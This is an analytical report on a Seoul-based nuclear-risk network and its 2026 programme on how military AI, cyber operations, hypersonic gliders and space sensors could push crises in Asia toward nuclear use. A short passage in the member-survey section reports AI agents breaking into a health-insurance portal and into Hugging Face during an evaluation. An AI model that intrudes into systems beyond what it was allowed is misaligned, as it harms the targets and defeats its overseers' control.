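# The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network on Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability in Asia

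## What is the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, and why does it study new technologies?

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) is a non-profit organisation in Seoul that brings together former and serving politicians, diplomats, military officers and scholars from across the region. It commissions research, holds private meetings and issues public appeals, mostly about reducing the danger of nuclear war. APLN's newsletter *Are Disruptive Technologies Reshaping the Asia-Pacific?* (22 June 2026) reported over 180 members from 24 countries. Its *About Us* page now gives 190 members from 26 countries, including 19 former foreign ministers. APLN says the Asia-Pacific is home to six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, which is correct only if the United States and Russia are counted along with China, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

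In January 2026 the network opened a research programme on how new military technologies affect nuclear risk. Older ways of limiting that risk were failing. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and in May the Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus on an outcome document. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three large nuclear powers. It sees more room for agreement on issues that involve both nuclear weapons and AI, because concern about AI has already prompted governments to talk.

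### Founding, leadership and money

Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, launched the network in Canberra on 18 May 2011 with thirty members from thirteen countries, including China, India and Pakistan. APLN's *Launch Statement* (2011) set the aim of a world in which nuclear threats are "contained, diminished and ultimately eliminated". Evans had co-chaired an international commission that recommended advocacy networks of this kind, and APLN followed the model of the European Leadership Network, founded a few months earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit then co-chaired by the former senator Sam Nunn and the broadcaster Ted Turner, gave both networks seed money.

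The network's secretariat was at the Australian National University for its first eight years. According to APLN's *Our History*, the Seoul office opened in September 2019, when Chung-in Moon, then a special adviser to South Korea's president, became the first full-time executive director. Shatabhisha Shetty, a co-founder of the European network, succeeded him in March 2021. Marty Natalegawa, a former foreign minister of Indonesia, succeeded Evans as chair six months later. Shetty and Natalegawa remain in office, and Moon is vice chair.

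The network's emphasis has shifted somewhat since 2011. It now describes its focus as "reducing nuclear weapons risks", although its publications still gave elimination as the final goal in 2024. Risk reduction is easier to raise with officials of nuclear-armed states because it does not require them to give anything up first. The study of new technologies also fits within this focus.

The network's funding comes project by project. APLN's *2025* (2025), its review of that year's work, credits the Carnegie Corporation of New York with funding a dialogue on US–China relations, NTI with work on nuclear safeguards, the Ploughshares Fund with a Pacific Islands project and the US Department of State with a maritime security project, but gives no amounts. MacArthur Foundation's *Asia Pacific Leadership Network* page lists $1,050,000 over three years from 2020 and $250,000 over two years from 2022.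 South Korea's foreign and unification ministries have also supported events and projects. The network calls itself independent, and nothing in these arrangements contradicts that, but the US and South Korean governments, whose policies it discusses, have helped pay for its work. NTI has also co-written some of the network's joint appeals. APLN's *New Research Vertical* (2026), which announced the technology programme, names no funder for it.

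### Who speaks in its publications

The network released fifty publications in 2025. Twenty-three were commentaries of a few pages, and only three were policy briefs, the longer format that makes up much of the technology programme. It also published fifteen columns in *The Korea Times*, a Seoul newspaper. Its authors include members, advisers and outsiders such as Ali Alkis of the NATO Defense College, who wrote on cyberattacks against nuclear facilities for the technology programme in August 2026.

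All of these give their authors' views. *What Should Be Done?* (Jackson, 2024) carries a typical disclaimer that the views are the author's own and do not necessarily reflect those of the network, its staff, its board or its funders. The same is true when the author holds a post at the network. Van Jackson and Manpreet Sethi are both senior research advisers there, but neither *What Should Be Done?* nor Sethi's brief on AI and deterrence, which opened the 2026 programme, is a statement of the network's position.

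Group statements come closest to a collective view, but they represent the views only of the people who sign them. In November 2025, over 80 members from 19 countries warned against a return to nuclear testing (APLN 2025). They made up roughly half of the network, which had 176 members at the end of that year. A February 2026 statement on safeguards against mistaken nuclear use had 75 signatories, but they came from Europe and the United States as well as Asia, and APLN's *A New Push for Nuclear Fail-Safe Measures* lists several other organisations that helped prepare the text.

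Much of the remaining work happens in private, through Track 2 dialogues between non-officials and Track 1.5 dialogues that also include officials, usually in a private capacity. During 2025 the network's staff met senior officials of China's foreign ministry, senior figures from India's nuclear force command and former officials of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, which runs that country's nuclear forces. Few research groups get such access, but outsiders can judge the meetings only by the summaries that the organisers choose to release.

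### Deterrence in a two-state crisis

The network's authors take a good deal of nuclear theory for granted. An invented case covers most of what a reader needs.

Suppose two neighbours, A and B, are fighting a border war with conventional weapons, and each also has fifty nuclear missiles. Neither uses them because each expects the other to retaliate with its own. This is deterrence by retaliation, and it depends on how many missiles would survive an attack. If A could destroy forty of B's missiles by surprise, the remaining ten would still be enough to wreck A's largest cities. B therefore has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, so A has nothing to gain by striking first.

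Now suppose A acquires better satellites and more accurate missiles, so that a surprise attack might destroy forty-eight of the fifty, along with interceptors that might stop the last two. B has as many missiles as before, but its leaders can no longer count on being able to retaliate. In peacetime they may build more. In the middle of a war their choices are worse: scatter the missiles, let local commanders fire them, launch at the first sign of attack, or strike before A does. A's leaders can see B's predicament, which gives them a reason to hurry too. Strategic stability means that rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms. Crisis stability, the part that concerns pressure to strike first during a confrontation, has broken down here. That pressure depends mainly on what B believes, so it is the same if A's new satellites work badly but B thinks they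 work well.

Surviving missiles are also useless unless someone can detect the attack, inform the leaders and carry their orders. These tasks fall to nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, which includes people as well as radars, satellites, cables and computers. *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, cites a projection that the United States will spend $154 billion modernising its NC3 between 2025 and 2034. An enemy who could disable B's NC3 would prevent B's second strike without destroying any missiles, so B will treat any interference with it as extremely serious.

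A conventional war can turn nuclear without anyone choosing it. For example, country A's air force might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft over the border. A's purpose is entirely conventional, but country B also relies on that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, so its leaders have to ask whether A is blinding them before a nuclear attack. If they raise the alert of their nuclear forces or fire, this is inadvertent escalation, because A meant to hit the radar but did not expect or intend B's response. The danger arises from entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, sensors or networks, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Benjamin Zala surveyed entanglement in Northeast Asia for the network some years before the present programme. According to APLN's *Emerging Tech* page, Zala found that it was contributing to an arms race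 as well as making crises more dangerous.

### Work before 2026

Others had already tried to establish which technologies matter most. In June 2021 the Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's College London published a report on emerging technologies and crisis stability. Marina Favaro, a consultant there, used machine learning to identify the technologies most likely to push a crisis past the nuclear threshold, and the network posted the work on its own site. In *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, Favaro (2021) concluded more broadly that technical change was speeding up, now came mainly from private firms, and was outrunning nuclear policy.

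A ranking helps a small organisation decide what to study. But no nuclear war has ever resulted from a cyberattack or a hypersonic missile, so an algorithm has no observed cases to learn from. The ranking has to be based on judgement or indirect evidence, and it can't be more reliable than they are.

The network's older papers also cover missile developments in Southern Asia, where China, India and Pakistan face one another. Two other pieces cover hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. In APLN's *Missile Defense* collection, Chris Gowe argued that informal talks were the way to bring China into controls on these weapons, with a framework among three powers as the distant goal. Katie Yoon examined how South Korea's development of hypersonic weapons could affect its relations with the North.

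The largest of the earlier efforts ran from May 2021 to March 2024. The network worked with the Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition at Nagasaki University and the Nautilus Institute, a think tank, to study how nuclear weapons might be used in Northeast Asia. In the first year, the researchers produced more than two dozen scenarios, focusing mainly on the Korean Peninsula. In the second, they chose five to represent the range of plausible cases and modelled the consequences. In the third, they studied remedies, which Jackson set out in the final report.

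Every path to nuclear use involved at least one of four recurring factors: poor communication, misperception of the enemy's acts or intentions, overconfidence that military force can coerce, and insensitivity to the pressures on the other side's leaders. Jackson distinguishes structural risk, which comes from arms competition and incentives for first use and exists even in calm periods, from situational risk, which comes from heavy reliance on threatening military signals. Northeast Asia has a great deal of both, a condition Jackson calls "nuclear precarity".

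The recommendations include diplomatic gestures, restraint by individual states and negotiated agreements, and several concern technology. States in the region should avoid targeting one another's nuclear command systems, including with drones and precision missiles. The United States, China and North Korea should renounce any system that would launch nuclear missiles automatically when radar detects an incoming attack. Japan should lead an effort to turn the American moratorium on one type of anti-satellite missile test into a regional one. Jackson concedes that some readers will find certain proposals far-fetched, but argues that the political conditions that make them seem so must change.

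The four factors are plausible and will be familiar to anyone who has read about the Cuban missile crisis. But they are limited as evidence because they describe scenarios that the project's own participants wrote. Misperception appears throughout the scenarios, which shows how specialists expect a nuclear war in Asia to begin but not how often misperception would lead to one. Technology is also secondary in this account, as it aggravates existing failures of judgement and communication.

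### The programme of 2026

The new programme, Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks, puts technology first. The network announced it on 23 January 2026 with Sethi's brief, and the June newsletter set out six areas:

- military AI and its effects on command and control
- hypersonic weapons and the shorter time they leave for decisions
- cyber weaknesses in nuclear infrastructure
- early-warning systems in space
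- conventional precision missiles
- fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use

The last of these is a remedy; the other five are sources of danger.

APLN's output has been uneven. Its *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks* page has listed at least fourteen publications, counting the four shown in March and the ten newest entries in November 2026. They are sorted by main subject below.

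| Area | Publications | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military AI | 8 | South Korea (two), Australia, China, Japan, India and Pakistan together; two on nuclear deterrence and nuclear systems generally |
| Cyber | 3 | Routes to escalation; security of nuclear facilities; Southeast Asian norms |
| Fail-safe reviews | 1 | Their value as a confidence-building measure |
| Hypersonic weapons | 0 | – |
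| Space-based early warning | 0 | – |
| Conventional precision missiles | 0 | – |
| Several areas at once | 2 | Chinese views on arms control; a survey of the network's members |

More than half of the work is about AI, and half of that concerns Australia, Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons. Their forces still matter because all three are American allies and could be involved in the opening stages of a war that later turned nuclear, but they are less directly connected to a nuclear decision than Chinese or Indian command systems are. Of the three cyber items, only Fei Su's is mainly about escalation. Alkis (2026), in *Building Nuclear Cyber Resilience in the Asia-Pacific*, examines how a facility copes when an attack cuts its communications or corrupts its monitoring data without affecting the reactor. That is a real safety problem, but a different one from an attack on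 the systems that carry launch orders.

The list also included earlier work. A brief on AI in nuclear systems by Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat had appeared by October 2025, and the network later placed it under the new heading.

The count understates the work on fail-safe reviews, which also have a separate project with workshops in Beijing and Islamabad. Hypersonic weapons and space have no separate project in the network's current work. Tianjiao Jiang's paper on Chinese views discusses space alongside AI and cyber, but only the older papers by Gowe and Yoon cover hypersonic weapons.

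## How could AI, cyber operations, hypersonic weapons and space systems lead to nuclear escalation?

New technologies can push a crisis towards nuclear war even if no machine has the authority to launch a weapon, because leaders act on information that sensors and software have collected and on what they believe a rival's weapons can do. *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi, 2026) notes wide agreement that humans should take part in nuclear decisions, but observes that AI already helps with intelligence gathering, data processing and target identification.

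### Sethi's four routes from AI to escalation

AI could lead to nuclear escalation by making states fear for the survival of their retaliatory forces. States protect nuclear missiles by moving them on trucks or putting them in submarines. AI can combine data from many sensors, pick out patterns and match targets to weapons, perhaps fast enough to hit a mobile launcher before it moves. Some analysts expect the same methods to expose submarines in deep water. A state that fears this may keep its weapons on high alert so that it can fire before it loses them. High alert leaves less time to catch an error, which makes a mistaken launch more likely.

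The threatened state may also build weapons that can evade detection. Sethi cites Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. It is a weak example because Russia has presented it mainly as an answer to American missile defences.

**Doubt about NC3.** A nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system has to deliver every valid order and block every invalid one, and encryption helps with both. Sethi argues that an enemy who could break the encryption could read secret messages or insert false ones, and that even suspecting such a breach raises the risk of escalation.

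Sethi attributes the danger to "AI advances in quantum computing", a phrase that conflates two technologies. A quantum computer would break codes by running algorithms designed for its hardware, without machine learning. AI may help researchers find better attacks, but the quantum computers needed to carry them out are developing separately. The known attacks mainly threaten public-key encryption, which lets parties set up a secure link without sharing a secret in advance. Systems that use secret keys distributed in advance are much less vulnerable.

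Someone could also use AI to fabricate a video of a national leader threatening a nuclear attack, and false stories like this could inflame the public on both sides. A government could check in other ways whether the threat was real, so public pressure on leaders in a crisis seems a more likely effect than a launch in direct response.

Faster targeting could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, although Sethi grants that faster analysis can give them longer to think. An army that can find, track and strike targets faster will tend to do so, and its opponent then has to respond faster too. Each side may climb several steps of escalation before diplomats have had time to propose a way out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy chose a naval blockade partly because it was slow. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*,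 add that current AI systems could flood leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their existing psychological blind spots.

AI could therefore give commanders more time to decide if they use the minutes it saves to think, or less if they use them to act sooner. Sethi gives good reasons to expect that they will act sooner, but no example of this happening between nuclear-armed states.

**Inflated beliefs about a rival's abilities could lead to escalation even if the technology doesn't work.** If a government believes that a rival's AI will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear forces, it may plan to strike first, or threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war to make up for its weakness. The rival may also trust its own systems too much. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who thought AI might undermine stability because it works "just well enough to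 feed uncertainty".

The fear of losing one's missiles and the belief that a rival can win are the same mechanism, described first in terms of the technology and then in terms of what people think of it. In the earlier example, country B's leaders were under pressure whether or not country A's new satellites worked.

Sethi then concedes that no attacker can be certain a first strike will disarm its enemy, with or without AI, and that this uncertainty "keeps the foundation of nuclear deterrence intact". The concession weakens much of the argument. It is convincing for a leader who is choosing between attack and peace, since even one surviving missile could destroy a city, but less so for a leader who thinks war is about to begin anyway. Such a leader compares striking first with being struck first, and may settle for destroying only part of the enemy's force. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the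 Risk of Nuclear War*, lists several motives for using nuclear weapons first. Two of them, pre-empting an attack that a leader believes is coming and firing weapons for fear of losing them, do not require any confidence in a disarming strike.

The concession also depends on the size of the arsenal. Sethi applies it to states with "reasonably secure second-strike capabilities", and a country with a few dozen land-based missiles has less reason to feel secure than one with hundreds at sea. Sethi's reasoning makes a planned surprise attack look unlikely but offers little reassurance about the dangers of a crisis. The safeguards in the brief, such as keeping launch controls physically separate from early-warning networks, are suited to those dangers.

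### Cyber operations against nuclear command

According to APLN, the programme's paper on this route, *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus And Escalation Pathways*, examines how cyber incidents could undermine nuclear stability and how states could reduce the risk. Its author, Fei Su, is a senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The danger begins when the victim can't establish the purpose of an intrusion.

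Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, identifies three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. First, it could mistake spying for sabotage. Foreign code found in a network that carries missile warnings may only be copying files, but spying and sabotage need much the same access, and the state has no time to find out which it is facing. Second, malware aimed at conventional forces might spread by accident into nuclear systems. Finally, a third party might break in, and the state might blame its adversary.

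An intruder could also alter warning data, making an attack appear on B's screens when none was under way, or hiding a real one. Once B's officers discover the tampering, they also have to doubt correct warnings. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) judges attacks that exploit trust in data to be the most dangerous. Schneider also finds that highly centralised command nodes, which make a network efficient, can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex networks shared with conventional forces make inadvertent escalation and accidental use more likely. A government that spreads its command functions over more sites to remove a tempting target may therefore add complexity that raises the risk of inadvertent escalation and accidental use.

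In the last step, B loses confidence that it can retaliate. Its missiles are intact, but its leaders no longer know whether an order to fire would get through, so they face the same bad choices as if A could destroy the missiles. Acton argues that fear of such operations could create pressure to use weapons before losing them, regardless of how well the operations would work.

Ariga (2026) points out that officers in Northeast Asia are more likely to mistake a false automated alert or a data fault for a sign of an imminent strike, because forces there are at high readiness and missile tests are frequent.

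There is little evidence for the whole chain. In an interview about this research, Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider concedes that there is very little data on cyber and nuclear weapons together. Schneider proposes reasoning from the far larger record of cyber operations in conventional settings, and dropping analogies with Pearl Harbor or 11 September, which draw attention to the worst cases or to ones that will probably never occur. That record is a better foundation than analogy, but nuclear networks are more isolated than most, and leaders may react differently when national survival is at stake. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes cyber threats to nuclear weapons as genuine but "still in their infancy", and predicts that they will grow as arsenals depend more on computers.

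An earlier APLN study by Peter Hayes, then the network's research director, found that serious incidents between nuclear-armed states had occurred about once every three years and that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems had contributed to each. None ended in nuclear use. The record shows that these systems often make crises worse, but not how likely a crisis is to end in war or how much cyber operations would add to the risk.

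### Entangled forces in Northeast Asia

Cyberattacks, like bombs and missiles, can damage systems that nuclear and conventional forces share. Zala (2024), in *Nuclear-Conventional Entanglement in Northeast Asia*, argues that the mixing of these forces, which creates this danger, is growing in the region.

Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an enemy that sees one leave its base can't tell which it carries. Chatham House's *Entanglement of Conventional and Nuclear Command and Control*, which deals with NATO's forces, lists communications satellites, early-warning systems, radars and transmitters among the equipment that both nuclear and conventional forces use for warning and communication. According to ROLES, a research programme at the University of Tokyo, the United States, Russia, China and North Korea all field nuclear and dual-capable systems in Northeast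 Asia. Japan and South Korea also have advanced conventional missiles and missile defences there.

In a war, each side would have sound military reasons to hit such targets early. The earlier example of the bombed radar also applies to a missile brigade whose conventional missiles are sinking A's ships. If B responds to its loss by dispersing its remaining nuclear missiles or threatening to use them, A will think B began the nuclear escalation, because A believes it is fighting a conventional war.

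Bowers (2022) regards a "counterforce dilemma" as the most serious threat to stability in East Asia. The conventional weapons of the United States, China and others in the region can threaten a rival's nuclear forces whether or not anyone intends it, so the rival looks for a more secure way to retaliate. These weapons are also central to conventional defence, so their owners can't easily give them up.

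Zala mainly proposes that states combine deterrent threats with more reassurance. A state that threatens attacks must also convince its rival that they will stop if the rival shows restraint. Alliances make this difficult. For example, Washington might be trying to signal to Pyongyang that North Korea's nuclear forces are safe while South Korea, in its own defence, fires conventional missiles at launchers that might be carrying nuclear warheads. North Korea would then receive contradictory messages from the same alliance. Zala wants allies to prepare for such situations and calls this "crisis management interoperability".

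The entanglement argument has a firmer basis than most predictions about AI because dual-capable missiles and shared bases already exist, but how leaders would interpret an attack on them is still a guess. Technology may not be the largest source of danger either. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) reports a forecasting exercise in which experts considered how the two countries might reach a nuclear exchange in the period up to 2030. They thought an exchange improbable, and they judged a political choice, the forward deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific, most likely to increase the risk. These are also forecasts, and they cover only the United States and China.

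### Hypersonic weapons and warning from space

A hypersonic glider, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide towards its target, shortens radar warning because it flies low. A common argument is that the speed of hypersonic weapons leaves leaders no time to decide, but long-range ballistic missiles are faster.

Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides distant objects close to the surface. A radar at ground level can see a target up to a distance in kilometres of about 4.12 times the square root of the target's height in metres. It can therefore see a glider at a height of 40 km (40,000 metres) from about 820 km away. At 2.4 km a second, roughly seven times the speed of sound, the glider could reach the radar in less than six minutes. The same radar could see a ballistic missile at a height of 400 km from about 2,600 km away.

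The table extends this example to two weapons launched from 3,000 km away. The calculation uses constant speeds and leaves out the time each rocket takes to climb.

| Illustration | Glider | Ballistic missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 40 km | 400 km |
| Distance at which ground radar sees it | 824 km | 2,606 km |
| Speed over the ground | 2.4 km/s | 3.7 km/s |
| Flight time | 20.8 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
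| Warning from radar alone | 5.7 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Extra warning from a satellite that sees the launch | 15.1 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The hypersonic glider takes seven minutes longer to arrive than the ballistic missile. A defender with working infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, detects both launches almost immediately and so has more warning of the glider. Without the satellites, the defender loses about 15 minutes of warning against the glider and less than two against the ballistic missile. For a state that faces gliders, losing its satellites is therefore a greater danger than the gliders' speed.

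In practice, radars on ships, on aircraft or in allied countries closer to the launch site would detect the glider sooner. Satellites can detect a launch but can't show where a glider will land, because it can turn in flight. A government might therefore know for many minutes that something was coming but not whether its country was the target.

The satellites that watch for a nuclear attack are also entangled with conventional war. They can detect conventional missile launches and alert missile defences, which gives an enemy in such a war a reason to blind them. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, finds that neither national policies nor international forums have properly explored how operations in space, cyberspace and the information sphere could lead to nuclear use in new ways.

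Gliders also weaken a long-standing protection against false alarms. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, a cautious government treats a warning as real only when two physically different kinds of sensor agree, usually a satellite's infrared camera and a radar. In the illustration, the radar confirms the glider with less than six minutes left, so leaders who want more time have to trust the satellite alone. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China, which is preparing to retaliate on warning of an attack, probably lacks this double check, and they conclude that the gap raises the risk of a false alarm.

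### What the network's members fear most

Between January and March 2026, APLN (2026) asked about 150 of its members how various technologies would affect the region. It received 46 valid replies, a response rate of 31 per cent. The respondents came from at least 15 countries and included ten ambassadors, two generals and eight professors.

| Technology | Negative or very negative | Very negative |
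| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber capabilities targeting NC3 | 91% | 52% |
| Hypersonic delivery | 91% | 15% |
| Autonomous weapons | 74% | – |
| AI in military decision-making | 70% | 26% |

APLN's headline called cyberattacks on NC3 "the greatest emerging threat", but they only tied with hypersonic weapons on total negative answers. The two differed in intensity, with about 24 people rating the cyber threat very negative and about seven giving hypersonic weapons that rating. That gap is wide enough to be meaningful among the people who replied. It is weaker evidence of opinion across the whole network, because the 24 are about a sixth of those APLN asked, and members who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer. APLN describes the results as a barometer of elite opinion, not as statistically representative.

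The wording probably also raised the cyber item's score. It specified an attack on nuclear command, which hardly anyone could regard as harmless, whereas "AI in military decision-making" covers everything from supply planning to targeting, so the 91 and 70 per cent figures are not fully comparable. APLN gives the result more weight because many respondents have direct experience of nuclear command, but it doesn't say how many, and that experience isn't evidence about cyberattacks that haven't happened yet.

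Half the respondents chose "don't know / no particular impact" for quantum computing. APLN reads this as a candid admission that the effects are unclear, but some respondents may have chosen the option because they expected little to change.

A sample of this kind can show what a group of experienced people worried about in early 2026. APLN can reasonably use it to choose research topics, but not to estimate how likely any of the dangers is.

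The survey also treated cyber and AI as separate dangers, but cyberattacks by AI agents soon made that division harder to defend. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Neither target was connected to nuclear weapons, and both were far easier to reach than a launch network. But because AI carried out both cyberattacks, a member asked to rate such an event would have had to choose a category arbitrarily. Joel Petersson Ivre,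 who ran the survey, had already said in APLN's *Cyber attacks on command and control infrastructure greatest nuclear risk, expert survey* (2026) that the two risks "certainly intersect".

APLN planned a second survey for October 2026, which could have recorded whether these intrusions changed members' views. APLN's survey page still lists only the first survey.

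## How do the risks differ among the region's main powers?

Armed forces across Asia want AI for much the same tasks: watching borders, finding targets and helping commanders decide faster. The risks differ because each government fears a different rival and has different forces to lose. Akhtar (2022), in *Technological Determinism and Challenges to Deterrence in Southern Asia*, describes a "strategic chain" that runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. When a country in the chain arms against the one ahead of it, it alarms the one behind it.

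Contributors to the network tend to blame a stronger rival of their own country for the region's risks. Tianjiao Jiang, in Shanghai, blames the United States. Manpreet Sethi, in New Delhi, argues that China's fast-growing arsenal is reshaping the region, according to APLN's *Can South Korea Help Manage Nuclear Risk in the Age of AI?* (2026). Rabia Akhtar, in Lahore, says India's build-up has forced Pakistan into an arms race.

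### China and the United States

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are moving from "informatisation", which links units through data networks, to "intelligentisation", in which AI and automation take over much of the sensing, judging and acting. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, traces the priority to Xi Jinping, who called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces at the Communist Party's 2022 congress. Chinese writers hope that AI will let the PLA "overtake on a curve", passing a stronger military while the technology of war is changing, as a driver might pass a faster car on a bend. Yuan judges that China hasn't yet overtaken the United States but is closing the gap quickly.

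The PLA is working on software that advises commanders, systems that select and track moving targets, and AI for jamming and cyber defence. It has also placed sensors in the oceans and in space. Their eventual purpose, according to a study Yuan quotes, is to track American submarines around the world.

China's military faces several obstacles to adopting AI. Algorithms make errors that nobody can predict or explain, and an enemy could contaminate the training data so that a system misidentifies objects. Good data are also scarce, which is unsurprising for a military that last fought a major war in 1979. Chinese analysts still have fairly little trust in AI and insist on human intervention in nuclear command. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study that Yuan cites, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues likewise find that many PLA decision-makers are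 beginning to recognise these difficulties, and that adopting AI could create weaknesses for an adversary to exploit.

Chinese analysts worry most about a route to escalation in which American AI finds China's launchers on land and at sea, putting China in the position of country B. Yet Yuan also reports that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear-armed states can protect their forces by hardening, hiding and duplicating them. These views are compatible if the experts expect the protections to work but can't be sure they will in a war.

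The sourcing here is thin. Yuan's account of how American AI would upset the nuclear balance cites an article that Jiang co-wrote, so the network's two papers on China are not independent on this point. The footnote to the claim that American military AI increases the risk of nuclear use is only a placeholder, "Chinese sources here". Public information about AI in China's own NC3 is also scarce, so the paper is a better guide to Chinese analysts' fears than to what China is building.

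China could also start the escalation. Yuan notes that Chinese thinking about a war over Taiwan includes the benefits and risks of striking American dual-use satellites first. If those satellites are also used to detect nuclear attacks, the strike would raise the same doubt in Washington as the bombing of the radar in the earlier example.

Yuan wants the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to replace their separate promises of human control with a joint one. Yuan also wants Washington to talk to Beijing through official and unofficial channels, with AI developers taking part, and favours a binding agreement that AI should play no role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would go well beyond requiring human control, because it would also cover software that sorts warning data, which already influences what leaders decide. It would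 also be hard to negotiate. Both China and the United States declined to endorse the February 2026 declaration from the latest summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and analysts Yuan cites think Beijing wants to keep its options open.

#### Jiang on the 2025 white paper

On 27 November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control, the first to give a chapter to space, cyberspace and AI. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) expects Beijing to take a more active part in negotiating rules for these areas. In Jiang's reading, Beijing attributes the growing danger to the "unilateralism of specific countries" rather than to the technologies themselves. In the text that China Daily published, Beijing complains of a "certain country", plainly the United States, that keeps a massive nuclear stockpile and strengthens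 its ability to fight a nuclear war.

Jiang objects first to Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX, which could supply communications and intelligence in a war. Its satellites might also carry interceptors or jammers for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence project. Jamming is reversible and hard to attribute, so a state might use it to probe an opponent during a crisis and provoke an unexpected response. Jiang also objects to American "left-of-launch" plans, which aim to disable missiles before launch, partly through cyberattacks on command systems.

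Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The war in Ukraine has shown that a commercial satellite network can matter in combat, and any nuclear-armed state would worry about a plan to disable missiles through their command systems. Jiang raises the arming of Starlink only as a possibility. Jiang also suggests Starlink could destroy much of China's space fleet by collision, but the debris would threaten Starlink's own satellites.

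No American author answers Jiang in the programme, but a reply could point to China's rapidly growing nuclear arsenal and to the "Typhoon" cyber campaigns that Washington accuses it of conducting against American targets. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, an American analysis of the same white paper, describes China as accepting transparency selectively and on its own terms. It also finds that China's declared principles, including its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, have lasted for thirty years. Both governments can cite real actions by the other, and both describe their own build-ups as responses.

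Jiang makes eight proposals to the two governments. The most specific are these:

- Reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons, and compare what each side means by it.
- Promise not to attack AI systems inside each other's NC3, including by poisoning their data.
- Keep nuclear-armed drones out of the Taiwan Strait and South China Sea, then work towards a global ban.
- Set procedures for incidents involving unmanned craft and satellites, perhaps modelled on civil aviation's accident investigations, and open new hotlines that would work in extreme conditions.

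The promise on NC3 would address a serious danger but is the hardest to keep. To avoid a shared network node, an attacker has to know that nuclear forces use it, and neither military wants to tell the other which nodes those are. Both countries would give up much less by restricting drones, since neither is known to have deployed nuclear-armed ones in those waters. Jiang admits that the package falls far short of verifiable assurances.

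### The Korean Peninsula

South Korea has moved from discussing military AI to using it. Its army has fewer young men to recruit each year, and AI already analyses surveillance footage along the border with the North. According to Choi's *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026), the budget for AI-based command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving rose fourfold in 2026, to 142.7 billion won. That is equivalent to only 2.4 per cent of the year's defence research budget.

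South Korea's uses of emerging technologies that most directly affect nuclear risk are in its "three-axis system", a plan to defeat North Korean missiles with conventional weapons.

| Part of the system | Purpose | Planned role of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill Chain | Destroy missiles before launch | Identify and track targets; speed up the decision to strike |
| Korean Air and Missile Defense | Intercept missiles in flight | Predict flight paths; assign interceptors; filter out false alarms |
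| Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation | Answer an attack with a large missile strike | Manage target lists; assess damage; advise commanders |

Choi argues that North Korea may use nuclear weapons early if it believes this system could find and destroy its arsenal. South Korea can create this pressure without having nuclear weapons itself, and its AI only has to seem effective to Pyongyang. South Korea's forces will also depend on a few network hubs, so a limited North Korean attack on one might paralyse their command. Seoul or Washington could mistake it for the start of a larger attack and respond more forcefully than the North expected.

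Choi first recommends that South Korea and the United States agree on safeguards for AI in their combined command, so that software doesn't determine how fast a conflict moves. She doesn't say what the safeguards should contain. By her account, Seoul hopes to take over wartime command from Washington in 2028, and the AI-equipped version of the allies' command system is due in 2029. The allies would do well to agree on the safeguards before that system is in service.

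She also wants AI designed to calm crises. Automated border monitoring could show whether both sides were keeping their agreements, without intrusive inspections. South Korea's government has similarly argued to the United Nations that better analysis of other actors' behaviour can reduce miscalculation. Accurate cameras might well prevent a clash over a false alarm, but they would not ease North Korea's fear that its missiles are vulnerable, and better surveillance further north would increase that fear.

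#### Could South Korean standards influence the North?

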